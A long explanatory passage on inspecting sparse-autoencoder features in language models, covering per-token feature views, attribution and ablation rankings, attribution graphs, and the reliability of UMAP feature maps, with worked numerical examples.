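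The largest effect in the month feature's list is on feature 6810, whose activation increases more than three times as much as the next feature's. Feature 6810 is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. Ranking by the raw change in activation favours such features, so readers have to skip them to find the digits. The display also depends on the affected features' labels, which may be wrong.

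Chalnev and colleagues used these measurements to build better steering vectors. They used the measured effects of 50,000 steering vectors to learn to predict which features a new vector would increase, then constructed vectors to increase a chosen feature. Across nine topics, the constructed vectors had an average best score of 0.36 for staying on topic and coherent, compared with 0.13 for the features' own directions. The difference was largest for London, where the feature's own direction didn't make the model mention the city even at high strengths, while the constructed vector scored 0.54. So the direction that represents a concept in a text can be a poor way to make the model write about it.

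EffectVis measures finished text, so it includes effects that build on each other. Once steering has made the model write the first digit of a year, that digit makes the other three likely even without further steering. The list doesn't distinguish the feature's own influence from these later effects. It also shows the effect of adding the feature throughout a text, most of which would not normally activate it. To find out what the month feature does after "1st of January", a reader has to examine that text when the feature is at its natural strength and the other features are present.

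## How can a reader see which features matter in one text?

A feature page shows one feature across many texts. A reader who wants to know why a model continued a particular prompt as it did needs to see all the features that are active on that one text.

Running the text through the model and the SAE once produces a table of activations, with a row for each token and a column for each feature in the dictionary. In a typical display, the reader chooses a token, sees a list of its active features, and picks one to shade the whole text by that feature's activation on each token. The shading shows whether the feature is specific to the chosen token or active throughout the passage.

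### Views of a single text

Bricken and colleagues' per-token view covers 25 texts, and readers can't enter their own. McDougall (2024) removed this limit in *SAE Visualizer*. His code library, sae_vis, reproduces Anthropic's feature pages and adds a prompt view, which accepts any text and lists the features that score highest on it. Users choose a token and a ranking from menus. According to SourcePulse's *sae_vis*, a third-party summary of the library, the rankings include activation strength and effect on token prediction. McDougall no longer actively maintains sae_vis, but SAELens, a larger library, uses a version of it.

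A display can also mark several features on one text. When Templeton and colleagues did this for Python code, showing only whether each feature was active, the result looked like the syntax highlighting in a code editor. They also found features that are active at particular positions in a list, whatever the items are. None of these is active on the first line, probably because the text can't be identified as a list until the second. A reader would struggle to notice this pattern from short excerpts on separate feature pages.

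These displays are easy to read because someone has already picked the features. A complete list is much harder to use. Among the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet, the highest average was just under 300 active features per token. At that rate, a 13-token prompt could have almost 4,000 combinations of feature and token, too many for a reader to look up one by one. What the reader learns therefore depends mostly on which features the display puts at the top.

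### Activation, attribution and ablation

The simplest ranking puts the features with the highest activations first. It needs no further calculation, but a feature can be strongly active on a text and have little effect on the model's prediction of the next word.

Attribution estimates how much a feature affects a chosen output. The reader picks a completion of interest, A, and a baseline token, B. The attribution of feature i at token t is:

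attribution = fᵢ(xₜ) × (dᵢ · gₜ)

Here fᵢ(xₜ) is the feature's activation at token t, and dᵢ is its direction. The vector gₜ is the gradient of the logit of A minus the logit of B, taken with respect to the activations at that token. The result estimates how much this difference would fall if the feature were zero at that token.

Suppose the activations have two entries and the gradient is (0.4, −0.3). Feature P has the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 3, so its attribution is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Feature Q has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 10. The dot product of its direction with the gradient is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, so its attribution is zero even though it is more than three times as active as P.

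Attribution uses a gradient that runs back from the output through all the later layers, so it includes the effects that a feature page's token list leaves out. It applies to one particular text, whereas the Jacobian lens averages over many texts.

Ablation measures the effect directly. The researcher sets the feature to zero at one token and records the change in the logit difference. For the underlines on the 2023 feature pages, by contrast, the feature was set to zero throughout the text. If removing feature P at one token lowered the difference by 1.1, the estimate of 1.2 would be close.

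| Ranking | What it measures | Cost for 13 tokens with 300 active features each |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | How strongly the feature is present | One run of the model |
| Attribution | Its estimated effect on A compared with B | One run and one backward pass, which gives the gradient |
| Ablation | Its actual effect on A compared with B | One run, and another for each of the 3,900 combinations |

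For a text of 1,000 tokens, ablation would take 300,000 runs. Templeton and colleagues therefore often used attribution to choose which features to ablate.

Attribution is least reliable where the model's response is far from linear. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in a feature may hardly affect it, so the gradient is close to zero. Removing the feature might still redirect the attention. Templeton and colleagues point to AtP*, a refined method that adjusts for this. Ablation can also mislead when two features carry the same information. Removing either one may change little because the other remains, so both will rank low even if the model's output depends on having at least one of them.

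### Sacramento or Albany

Templeton and colleagues compared the rankings on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude 3 Sonnet correctly completes with "Sacramento". They used "Albany", the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals, as a baseline. They then ablated every active feature.

The five features with the largest ablation effects represent Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, the team he played for. These are plausible steps from the player to the answer, and the same five features have the largest attributions, in a slightly different order. By activation, the Lakers feature ranks only 70th, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Three of the ten most active features are among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the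 ten with the largest attributions.

The features might have ranked highly only because they relate to Bryant. To check, the researchers changed the prompt to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, and the model completed it with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect, which makes sense because the state is irrelevant to the new question.

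In another prompt, John says that he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". With "sad" as the completion and "happy" as the baseline, attribution and ablation both rank a feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness as the top two. Ranking by average activation instead puts several features that respond to the start-of-text marker first, followed by the feature for wanting to be alone, one for "be" in phrases like "want to be", and one for the word "alone". These features describe the prompt's wording well but don't include the inference about John's mood.

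Across the John and Sacramento prompts, attribution correlated with ablation at about 0.81, while activation correlated with it at only 0.12. This is good evidence for attribution on these prompts, but there are only two, and Templeton and colleagues describe the Bryant example as "somewhat cherry-picked".

A feature's attribution also depends on the baseline. Suppose a feature for American cities adds 2 to the logits of both "Sacramento" and "Albany". Its attribution is zero when Albany is the baseline, but close to 2 when the baseline is the average logit over all tokens. The Albany baseline helps explain why the model chose Sacramento over Albany, while the average helps explain why it named a city at all. With some baselines, Templeton and colleagues found features broadly related to trivia questions or places. They suspect that these features lead the model to name a city rather than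 repeat the question as a statement.

On some other prompts, the top features represented only the words of the prompt or the upcoming output, with no steps in between. The team suspects that the intermediate steps happen before or after the middle layer, the only layer its dictionaries covered.

### Drawing the links between features

A ranking also can't show whether the Lakers feature helps to activate the California feature or the two affect the answer separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems with attribution graphs, which show features from every layer and the links between them. The paper applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

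Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. A single feature can therefore replace a chain of near-identical features that pass the same information from layer to layer. For one analogy about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

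To make the links easy to calculate, the researchers hold the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they take on the chosen prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear. The graph has four kinds of node:

- the tokens of the prompt
- each active feature at each token
- the possible next tokens, represented by their logits
- error nodes, which stand for the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

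An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight:

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature, and w is the direct effect of one unit of that activation on the target's input. This has the same form as the attribution formula, except that the target can be another feature and the calculation leaves out any route through a third feature. Such a route appears in the graph as two edges. A feature's total input is the sum of the edges that enter it. If a California feature received 1.5 from a Lakers feature, 0.8 from a token and −0.3 from an error node, its input would be 2.0.

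One example uses a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model has to complete the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words of the name. Features for "Digital" lead to features that promote words with D in the right position, and "Analytics" and "Group" have similar paths for A and G. All three paths lead to features that promote "DAG" itself.

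Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open models, with an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia. Its library, *circuit-tracer*, computes and displays graphs, and lets users change a feature's value to test a link in the graph. The library works with already trained transcoders, which saves a lot of computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and over 3,800 hours for the 9-billion version.

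### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers remove most of it before viewing it. They first convert the edges entering each node into shares of the total, ignoring their signs. If half of the output's input comes from feature F, and 40% of F's input comes from a certain token, that path gives the token an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on the output. A node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output. By default, the method keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the graph that remains. Because the shares ignore signs, the remaining nodes include features that work against the output as well as features that favour it.

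For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give the results of four settings. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from visible features and tokens, with anything pruned counted as error:

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

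A graph with 27 nodes is much easier to read than one with 236, but it accounts for far less of the model's computation. The team calls its thresholds arbitrary, and other papers use slightly different ones. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, keeps 80% of the influence for features and 95% for edges. A feature can be missing from a graph only because of the threshold, so readers who compare two graphs should check that both used the same settings.

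The researchers then group features by hand. In the acronym example, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but for this prompt it only matters that the word begins with D, so the researchers put the three into one box, called a supernode. They tried to automate the grouping, for example by clustering feature directions, but no method covered all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that would reduce this work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the graphs to models that also process images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

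The simplified diagrams in such papers show an interpretation as well as a measurement, because researchers have decided which features to group together, which to leave out and what to call each box. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem, and they don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the remaining diagram explains.

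### What the graph takes from feature pages

People name the nodes of a graph by reading feature pages, while the edges are calculated. Selecting a node in the team's viewer shows the feature's dataset examples and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Examples are usually enough to name features in early layers, and token lists help more with features in late layers. Features in the middle layers are harder to name, so the researchers also look at the features connected to them. The researchers sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

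Naming a feature wrongly can change the apparent explanation without changing any number in the graph. The researchers found this out when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. One feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, but from the dataset examples they took it to represent all sums that end in 5. The examples fit both descriptions because 6 + 9 = 15. A sum such as 17 + 28 distinguishes the two, since it would activate only a feature for all sums that end in 5.

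The researchers could correct the mistake because addition has a limited set of inputs. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a square grid, with one number along each side. A feature that depends on the sum appears as a diagonal stripe, while one that depends on the last digits of both numbers appears as regularly spaced points. Few subjects allow a complete plot like this. They expect to make more mistakes with other features, such as the many slightly different ones involved in refusing a request.

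A node can also belong in a group for reasons its page doesn't make obvious. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the team's Michael Jordan group includes a feature that is more active on "synergy" than on his name. The feature is polysemantic, and only one of its meanings is relevant to the prompt.

### Testing the links

The graph gives exactly the same output as the real model on the chosen prompt because the error nodes correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so the match is not evidence that the links are right. Without the error nodes, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the model on only half of the test prompts.

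Changing features in the real model is a better test. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and ranked the effects on later features. This ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking by influence calculated from the edges. In a wider set of tests, the graph's underlying model and the real one responded similarly one layer after a change but diverged more and more over later layers, so long chains in a graph need more checking than short ones. A direct link is almost certain to pass if researchers keep the attention patterns fixed, because they calculated the link under the same condition. Testing whether a change to one feature reaches the output through the intermediate features shown in the graph is more informative.

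Results from image generators suggest that the links in the graph are more useful than knowing which features are active together. *DifFRACT* (2026) used both to find features that would change a colour the model tends to produce by default. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, features chosen from the graph changed the colour more often than features chosen by shared activity. They also destroyed the object less often, although they still destroyed a third of the objects.

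### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes receive no edges, so a reader cannot trace a path back past one. In one request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse. Better transcoders reduce this problem only gradually. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best of four designs routed about 62% of the influence through features on 100 prompts, against about 58% for two of the others.

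A bigger gap is that the graph includes the information that attention moves between tokens but not the reason for moving it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph links this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is probably that "Aunt" came just before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside the correct year without showing how the model recognised that year as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a separate display for attention heads, which plays a similar role to the feature page.

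Attribution graphs and per-token lists normally leave out inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the inability features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found these inability features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining features active on at least one prompt from each pair. Readers can do the same in an ordinary prompt view by entering two versions of a text that differ in one name and comparing the feature lists.

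## How is a two-dimensional map of features made, and what has it shown?

A two-dimensional map covers a whole dictionary of features at once, so a reader doesn't have to choose texts first, as they would to compare the feature lists of two texts. Each feature becomes a point, and similar features should end up close together.

### What counts as similar

Most maps compare feature directions by cosine similarity, which equals the dot product when both vectors have length one. Researchers can instead compare where two features are active, by recording their activations on the same tokens and taking the cosine similarity of the two lists. They can also compare the features' labels, using a language model that turns labels with similar meanings into similar vectors.

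The choice can change which features are neighbours. Suppose a dictionary has these three features. Of the five tokens, the first three are two full stops and the word "flour" from recipes, and the last two are a full stop and the word "appeal" from a court judgment.

| Feature | Active on | Direction | Activations on the five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Full stops in recipes | (0.8, 0.6) | 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 |
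| Q | Full stops in court judgments | (0.6, 0.8) | 0, 0, 0, 5, 0 |
| R | Everything in recipes | (0.8, −0.6) | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 |

P's direction has a similarity of 0.96 with Q's and 0.28 with R's, so P's nearest neighbour on a map of directions is Q. P's activations have a similarity of 0 with Q's and 0.82 with R's, so its nearest neighbour on a map of activations is R. On a map of labels, its nearest neighbour depends on how its label is worded. The label "sentence-ending punctuation" would probably put P near Q, while "the end of a cooking step" would probably put it near R.

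A feature's direction describes what it adds to the model's activations, so a map of directions groups features by their effects more than by the text that activates them. For example, the base64 features for letters and digits have similar directions, even though they tend to activate on different characters.

A map of directions needs no text, but it can only combine dictionaries learned from the same place in the same model. Neuron 5 of transformer A has no particular relation to neuron 5 of transformer B, so directions in the two models can't be compared. Bricken and colleagues therefore matched features across the two models by their activations on the same text. The median correlation between a feature in A/1 and its closest match in B/1 was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

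*Interactive SAE Feature Explorer*, a browser tool for features of the image model DINOv3, has one map based on activations and another based on directions, so a reader can check whether two features are neighbours on both.

### How UMAP places the points

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced the algorithm in *UMAP* (2018). They justify it with a good deal of topology, but the computation itself has two stages. It builds a weighted graph of neighbours from the original vectors, then arranges that graph in the plane:

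1. For each feature, find the k nearest other features. The distance between two features can be 1 minus their cosine similarity.
2. Convert each of these distances into a connection weight between 0 and 1, scaled to how crowded the feature's surroundings are.
3. Merge the weights into one graph, so that each pair of features has a single weight.
4. Give every feature a starting position in the plane, usually calculated from the graph so that strongly connected features start close together.
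5. Repeatedly pull connected features together and push randomly chosen ones apart, in smaller and smaller steps.

The weight from feature i to its neighbour j is:

w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the two features, and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, which therefore gets a weight of 1. The algorithm sets σᵢ so that the weights from i to its k neighbours add up to log₂ k.

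Suppose k is 4, so the weights must add up to 2. A feature in a crowded region has neighbours at distances of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.12. With σ at about 0.014, their weights are 1, ½, ¼ and ¼. A feature in an emptier region has neighbours at 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.60. Its σ is ten times as large, so its neighbours get the same weights. UMAP therefore connects nearest neighbours as strongly in a sparse region as in a dense one.

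Two features may give each other different weights, since each uses its own scale. The merged weight is:

w = w(i→j) + w(j→i) − w(i→j) × w(j→i)

If the two weights are ½ and ¼, the merged weight is 0.625. If only one feature has the other among its k neighbours, the merged weight is that feature's weight.

To compare the graph with the picture, UMAP also needs a measure of closeness in the plane. For two points at a distance r, it uses:

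v = 1 / (1 + a·r²ᵇ)

This is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constants a and b control how quickly it falls. The loss adds up the mismatch between w and v over all pairs of points:

C = Σ [w ln(w/v) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/(1 − v))]

For a pair with w = 1, only the first term remains and the loss is −ln v, which is 0.11 if the points are close (v = 0.9) and 2.30 if they are far apart (v = 0.1). For a pair with no connection (w = 0), the loss is −ln(1 − v), which is 2.30 if the points are close and 0.11 if they are far apart. The loss therefore falls when connected points move together and unconnected points move apart.

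A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to adjust one by one at every step. UMAP instead samples connected pairs in proportion to their weights and pulls the two points in each pair together. Each time, it also pushes one of them away from a few other points picked at random.

The person making the map controls three main settings:

- **The number of neighbours, k.** A small k preserves fine detail but tends to break the map into many small islands. A large k shows more of the overall arrangement and averages out the detail.
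- **The minimum distance.** This sets a and b, and so determines how tightly points can pack together. McInnes and colleagues regard it as mostly a matter of appearance. A larger value spreads points out and makes them easier to select.
- **The random seed.** UMAP uses chance in its approximate search for neighbours and in its sampling of pairs, so the same features produce a different picture with a different seed.

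UMAP is fast enough for large dictionaries. McInnes and colleagues mapped 200,000 word vectors, each with 300 entries, in about six minutes. t-SNE, an older method with the same purpose, took about eleven minutes in the fastest version they tried.

### Activation atlases

Researchers used UMAP to survey neural networks before they had feature dictionaries. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues mapped Inception v1, the vision model with the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. Two of the team, Shan Carter and Chris Olah, later worked on the 2023 feature study.

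To build an activation atlas, researchers ran a million images through a network and recorded the activations at one random position in each image. They used UMAP to arrange the million vectors in a plane, divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated a synthetic image for each average. The atlas displays these images on the grid, and readers can zoom in to see a finer grid. In the atlas for one middle layer, the images change across the map from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, bare ground, sand and finally water.

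The team also found paths across the atlas, such as one along which the number of pieces of fruit seems to increase. They drew these paths on the finished map, and warn that a path that is smooth there may not be smooth in the original space.

A related display arranged the synthetic images by how strongly they favoured one class over another. One image that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like the red stitching on a baseball, so the team pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. The network classified the photograph as a great white shark. The team tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 images, and about two in five images changed to the intended class. These results supported the team's interpretation of the display, though the team tested only this one model.

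Each point in an atlas is a whole activation vector, which mixes everything the network represents at that position. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that an atlas doesn't show how these vectors combine simpler parts. Each point in a feature map is one of these parts. Atlases of two layers are also hard to compare, because similar images appear in unrelated positions. The 2023 feature maps avoid this problem by putting several dictionaries from the same layer into one layout.

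### Feature splitting on the 2023 map

Bricken and colleagues had noticed groups of related features, such as those for base64 and Arabic script, and used a map to see whether these groups also existed in the geometry of the dictionaries. They ran UMAP on the directions of all 20,992 features in A/0, A/1 and A/2 (the interactive version leaves out A/2). The base64 and Arabic-script features formed clusters, and there were many other tight clusters for specific contexts.

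The team's conjectured explanation is that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, many of which come in groups with similar directions. A small dictionary has room for only one or two features per group, so it learns broader features that cover roughly the whole group. A larger dictionary can split them. If this is right, choosing exactly the right dictionary size matters less than it might seem, and a small dictionary can serve as a summary of a large one.

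It also explains why related features would have similar directions. A feature's direction is a pattern of activity across the neurons, and in a one-layer model those neurons affect only the output. After a full stop, for instance, the next token is likely to begin with a space and a capital letter. Several features might be active on full stops in different kinds of text, but they would all need to promote such tokens, which similar patterns of neuron activity would do.

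The outputs are similar but not identical. Feature A/0/341, which is active on "the" in mathematical writing, has more specialised relatives in A/2:

| Feature | Kind of text | Some of the tokens it promotes after "the" |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/341 | Mathematics in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| A/2/15021 | Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| A/2/4878 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
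| A/2/2609 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

To trace how these features split, the team compared their activations rather than using the map. Its measure, masked cosine similarity, is the larger of two cosine similarities between a pair of features' activations, one computed only on tokens where the first feature is active and the other only on tokens where the second is. The team linked two features if the result was above about 0.4, a threshold it chose to keep the diagram readable.

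Restricting the tokens matters when one feature is much broader than the other. Suppose a broad feature has an activation of 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow one has the same activation on only four of those tokens. Their cosine similarity over all the tokens is 4 / (10 × 2) = 0.2, too low for a link, but over the narrow feature's four tokens it is 1.

These links can connect a narrow feature to more than one broad feature, which clusters on a map can't show. For example, the smallest dictionary has three features for technical writing, and they both split and merge in the larger dictionaries.

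Splitting may also explain some features in small dictionaries that seem pointless. Some are active on every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. The model could learn what usually follows "P" without the MLP, through the direct route from the current token to the output. The team inspected features manually, rather than using cosine similarity, and found many "P" features in larger dictionaries, each active in its own contexts and with its own effects on the output.

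Features do not always split as cleanly as in the base64 case, where the three features in A/1 seem to cover everything that A/0/45 covers. Chanin and colleagues describe a "math" feature that splits into "algebra" and "geometry", and warn that absorption makes such splits unreliable. On a map, a broad feature with gaps in its coverage would still look like a broad feature surrounded by narrower ones, so a reader has to compare their activations to find the gaps.

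### Neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They examined small neighbourhoods around chosen features, using the cosine similarity of feature directions to measure closeness across all three dictionaries.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is close to features for other places in San Francisco, including Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and nearby Solano County are somewhat further away, and features for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are further still. At least in this neighbourhood, features with similar directions therefore tend to have similar meanings.

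The map around an immunology feature has several clusters, one of which concerns weakened immune systems. Features for particular diseases, immune responses and the organs involved lie to one side of that cluster, and features for microscopic parts of the immune system and techniques such as vaccination lie to the other. A separate cluster concerns legal and social immunity.

The legal cluster is a little surprising if features are close only because they lead to similar outputs, since medical and legal texts continue quite differently after the word "immunity". Claude has many layers after the one these dictionaries describe, and a direction in that layer may also record which word the model has read. The 2023 explanation was for a one-layer model, so it may account for only part of the pattern in Claude.

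Different regions of the neighbourhood around an inner-conflict feature have different themes, although they don't form clear clusters. Features for balancing trade-offs are near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and relatively far from those for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt.

The team also found feature splitting. One San Francisco feature in the 1-million dictionary corresponds to two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million dictionary. Larger dictionaries can also add new features. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the same neighbourhood of the smallest dictionary, where even the closest features seem unrelated.

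A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept may still represent that concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can use several features together to refer to one thing. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would be enough to identify New York City. The smallest dictionary might represent earthquakes this way, and a map of single features would not show it.

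The findings from 2023 and 2024 rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Base64 and Arabic-script features form clusters | The 2023 map |
| Features for technical writing split and merge | Masked cosine similarity of activations |
| One San Francisco feature becomes two, then eleven | Cosine similarity of directions |
| The earthquake group has no counterpart in the smallest dictionary | Cosine similarity of directions |
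| Immunology features form clusters, and inner-conflict features form themed regions | The 2024 neighbourhood maps |

UMAP can distort distances, so findings that depend on a map are less secure until someone checks them against the original vectors. This is easy for a named group, since anyone with the dictionary can calculate the cosine similarities between its features. But in every case, people also had to interpret the features before they could call them related.

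### Browsing a map

Readers mostly use a map to find feature pages worth opening. They zoom in on a region, hover over points to see what they are, and select one to see its examples. For each selected point, *Interactive SAE Feature Explorer* shows the images that activate the feature most strongly, with the relevant parts highlighted. It also shows images from the 75th percentile of the feature's activations, so readers don't have to judge the feature by its extremes alone. Readers can name features and search for those names later, and they can use a separate panel to compare other dictionaries, such as one from an earlier layer.

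On the Gemma Scope map by Hussein and colleagues, hovering over a point shows the feature's label, and a search box shows whether the dictionary has a feature for a given topic. A separate clustering algorithm produces the coloured groups. Many of the features concern programming, which the team thinks probably reflects the training data. A rare feature takes up as much space as a common one, so the number of points in a region doesn't measure how often the model uses those features. The team doesn't specify which vectors it mapped, so a reader can't tell whether neighbouring features have similar effects, activate on similar text or only have similar labels.

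Points overlap badly on a map of a large dictionary. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, address this with a multi-level map of 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small open model. The top level shows only selected features, called landmarks. The software chooses them by taking random walks through the graph of neighbours and keeping the features that the walks visit most. Landmarks that represent more features have larger circles, and selecting a landmark produces a new map of only the features it represents.

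This map compares features by their labels. GPT-5 mini wrote each label from the 16 excerpts that activated the feature most strongly, and a text model turned the labels into vectors, so errors in the labels can affect the layout. One landmark expands into 20 features, including a group for placeholder markers such as pairs of double angle brackets. The prompt to GPT-5 mini used the same brackets to mark the activating token in each excerpt, and several of the published labels describe tokens "highlighted" or placed inside them. GPT-5 mini may have mistaken the added brackets for part of the text. If so, some of these features are neighbours only because their labels share that mistake. Readers can check by looking for the brackets in the original text.

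## Which parts of the map can be trusted?

Even a map made from accurate feature directions has to misplace some features, because a plane can't preserve all the distances between them. Bricken and colleagues' features occupy a space with 512 dimensions, which can hold 512 vectors of length one all at right angles to each other. Every pair of these vectors is √(1² + 1²) = √2 apart. In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

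The minimum distortion grows with the number of points. Suppose a map has n points, with the nearest pair 1 apart and the furthest pair D apart. Draw a disc of diameter 1 around each point. The discs don't overlap, so their total area is nπ/4. They also fit inside a region at most D + 1 across, whose area can't exceed π(D + 1)²/4. Therefore (D + 1)² is at least n, and:

D ≥ √n − 1

When 512 features are all equally far apart in the original space, the furthest pair on any flat map must be at least 21.6 times as far apart as the nearest pair, whichever algorithm makes the map.

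Real features aren't all at right angles, but unrelated ones may come close. In 512 dimensions, about 95% of pairs of random directions have a cosine similarity within 0.09 of zero, so they are between 1.35 and 1.48 apart. If most pairs of features in a dictionary are like this, the large distances contain little information, and a useful map has to focus on the few pairs that are unusually similar.

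### What UMAP keeps and what it gives up

UMAP does this by trying to keep neighbours together and mostly ignoring longer distances. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review, compared it with methods that prioritise longer distances, using 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers. UMAP produced clear clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics. Multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve every distance, produced a blur, as did principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the points onto the two directions in which they vary most. Those two directions captured less than 7% of the variation.

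UMAP may preserve even less of the data's structure than its published formula suggests, because it samples pairs of points. Damrich and Hamprecht analysed the effect of this sampling in *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) and found that UMAP is in effect optimised to reproduce only which points are among each other's k nearest neighbours, not the graded connection weights.

Coenen and Pearce warn in *Understanding UMAP* that the relative sizes of clusters mean essentially nothing, because UMAP scales distances according to how crowded each region is. For the same reason, the distances between clusters are probably meaningless. The horizontal and vertical axes have no direct interpretation.

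An empty gap between clusters can also be misleading. When de Bodt's team mapped the genomes of 3,450 people, they noted that someone with parents from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. Similarly, a feature related to two topics could end up in one topic's cluster, leaving a gap that makes the topics look more separate than they are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that maps made with t-SNE, an older method, are not a reliable guide to how strongly the original data are clustered.

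| What the map shows | What else could explain it | What to calculate from the original vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters are far apart | The starting layout, or random pushes between unconnected points | Average cosine similarity between features in the two clusters |
| One cluster is more spread out than another | The adjustment for crowding | Average cosine similarity within each cluster |
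| The gap between two clusters is empty | UMAP pulled the features in between into one cluster | Which features are similar to members of both clusters |
| Two features are neighbours | Lack of room elsewhere | How high each feature ranks among the other's nearest neighbours |

Neighbours are the most reliable part of a map because UMAP is designed to preserve them. Clusters are somewhat less reliable. Random noise can look clustered when k is small, and Coenen and Pearce found that UMAP failed to separate a tight cluster from a wide, sparse one surrounding it. A feature map might therefore fail to separate a group of near-duplicates from a looser group on the same topic.

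Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, based on earlier tests of these methods. They consider UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging how far apart points or clusters are, how dense a cluster is, or how well separated two classes are. They also reviewed 136 papers about visual analysis tools, 31 of which used UMAP, and found that researchers often used it for the unsuitable tasks. About 44% of the 136 papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

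Jeon and colleagues favour PCA or multidimensional scaling for the unsuitable tasks, but this may not help much with feature maps, because both methods did badly on the Wikipedia vectors. Calculating the similarities directly is more reliable and takes very little work for a few named features.

### The dispute over maps of cells

The most detailed measurements of UMAP's errors come from biology, where researchers map individual cells according to the activity of thousands of genes. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest neighbours on the map, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 when two lists are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7 for UMAP and t-SNE, so the two lists typically shared fewer than 14 of their 30 cells.

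Part of this loss happened before UMAP, since biologists usually reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions with PCA first. But when Chari and Pachter compared the map with the PCA version, the average distance was still above 0.8, equivalent to sharing at most about 10 of 30 neighbours. The final step to two dimensions therefore loses most of a cell's neighbours on its own.

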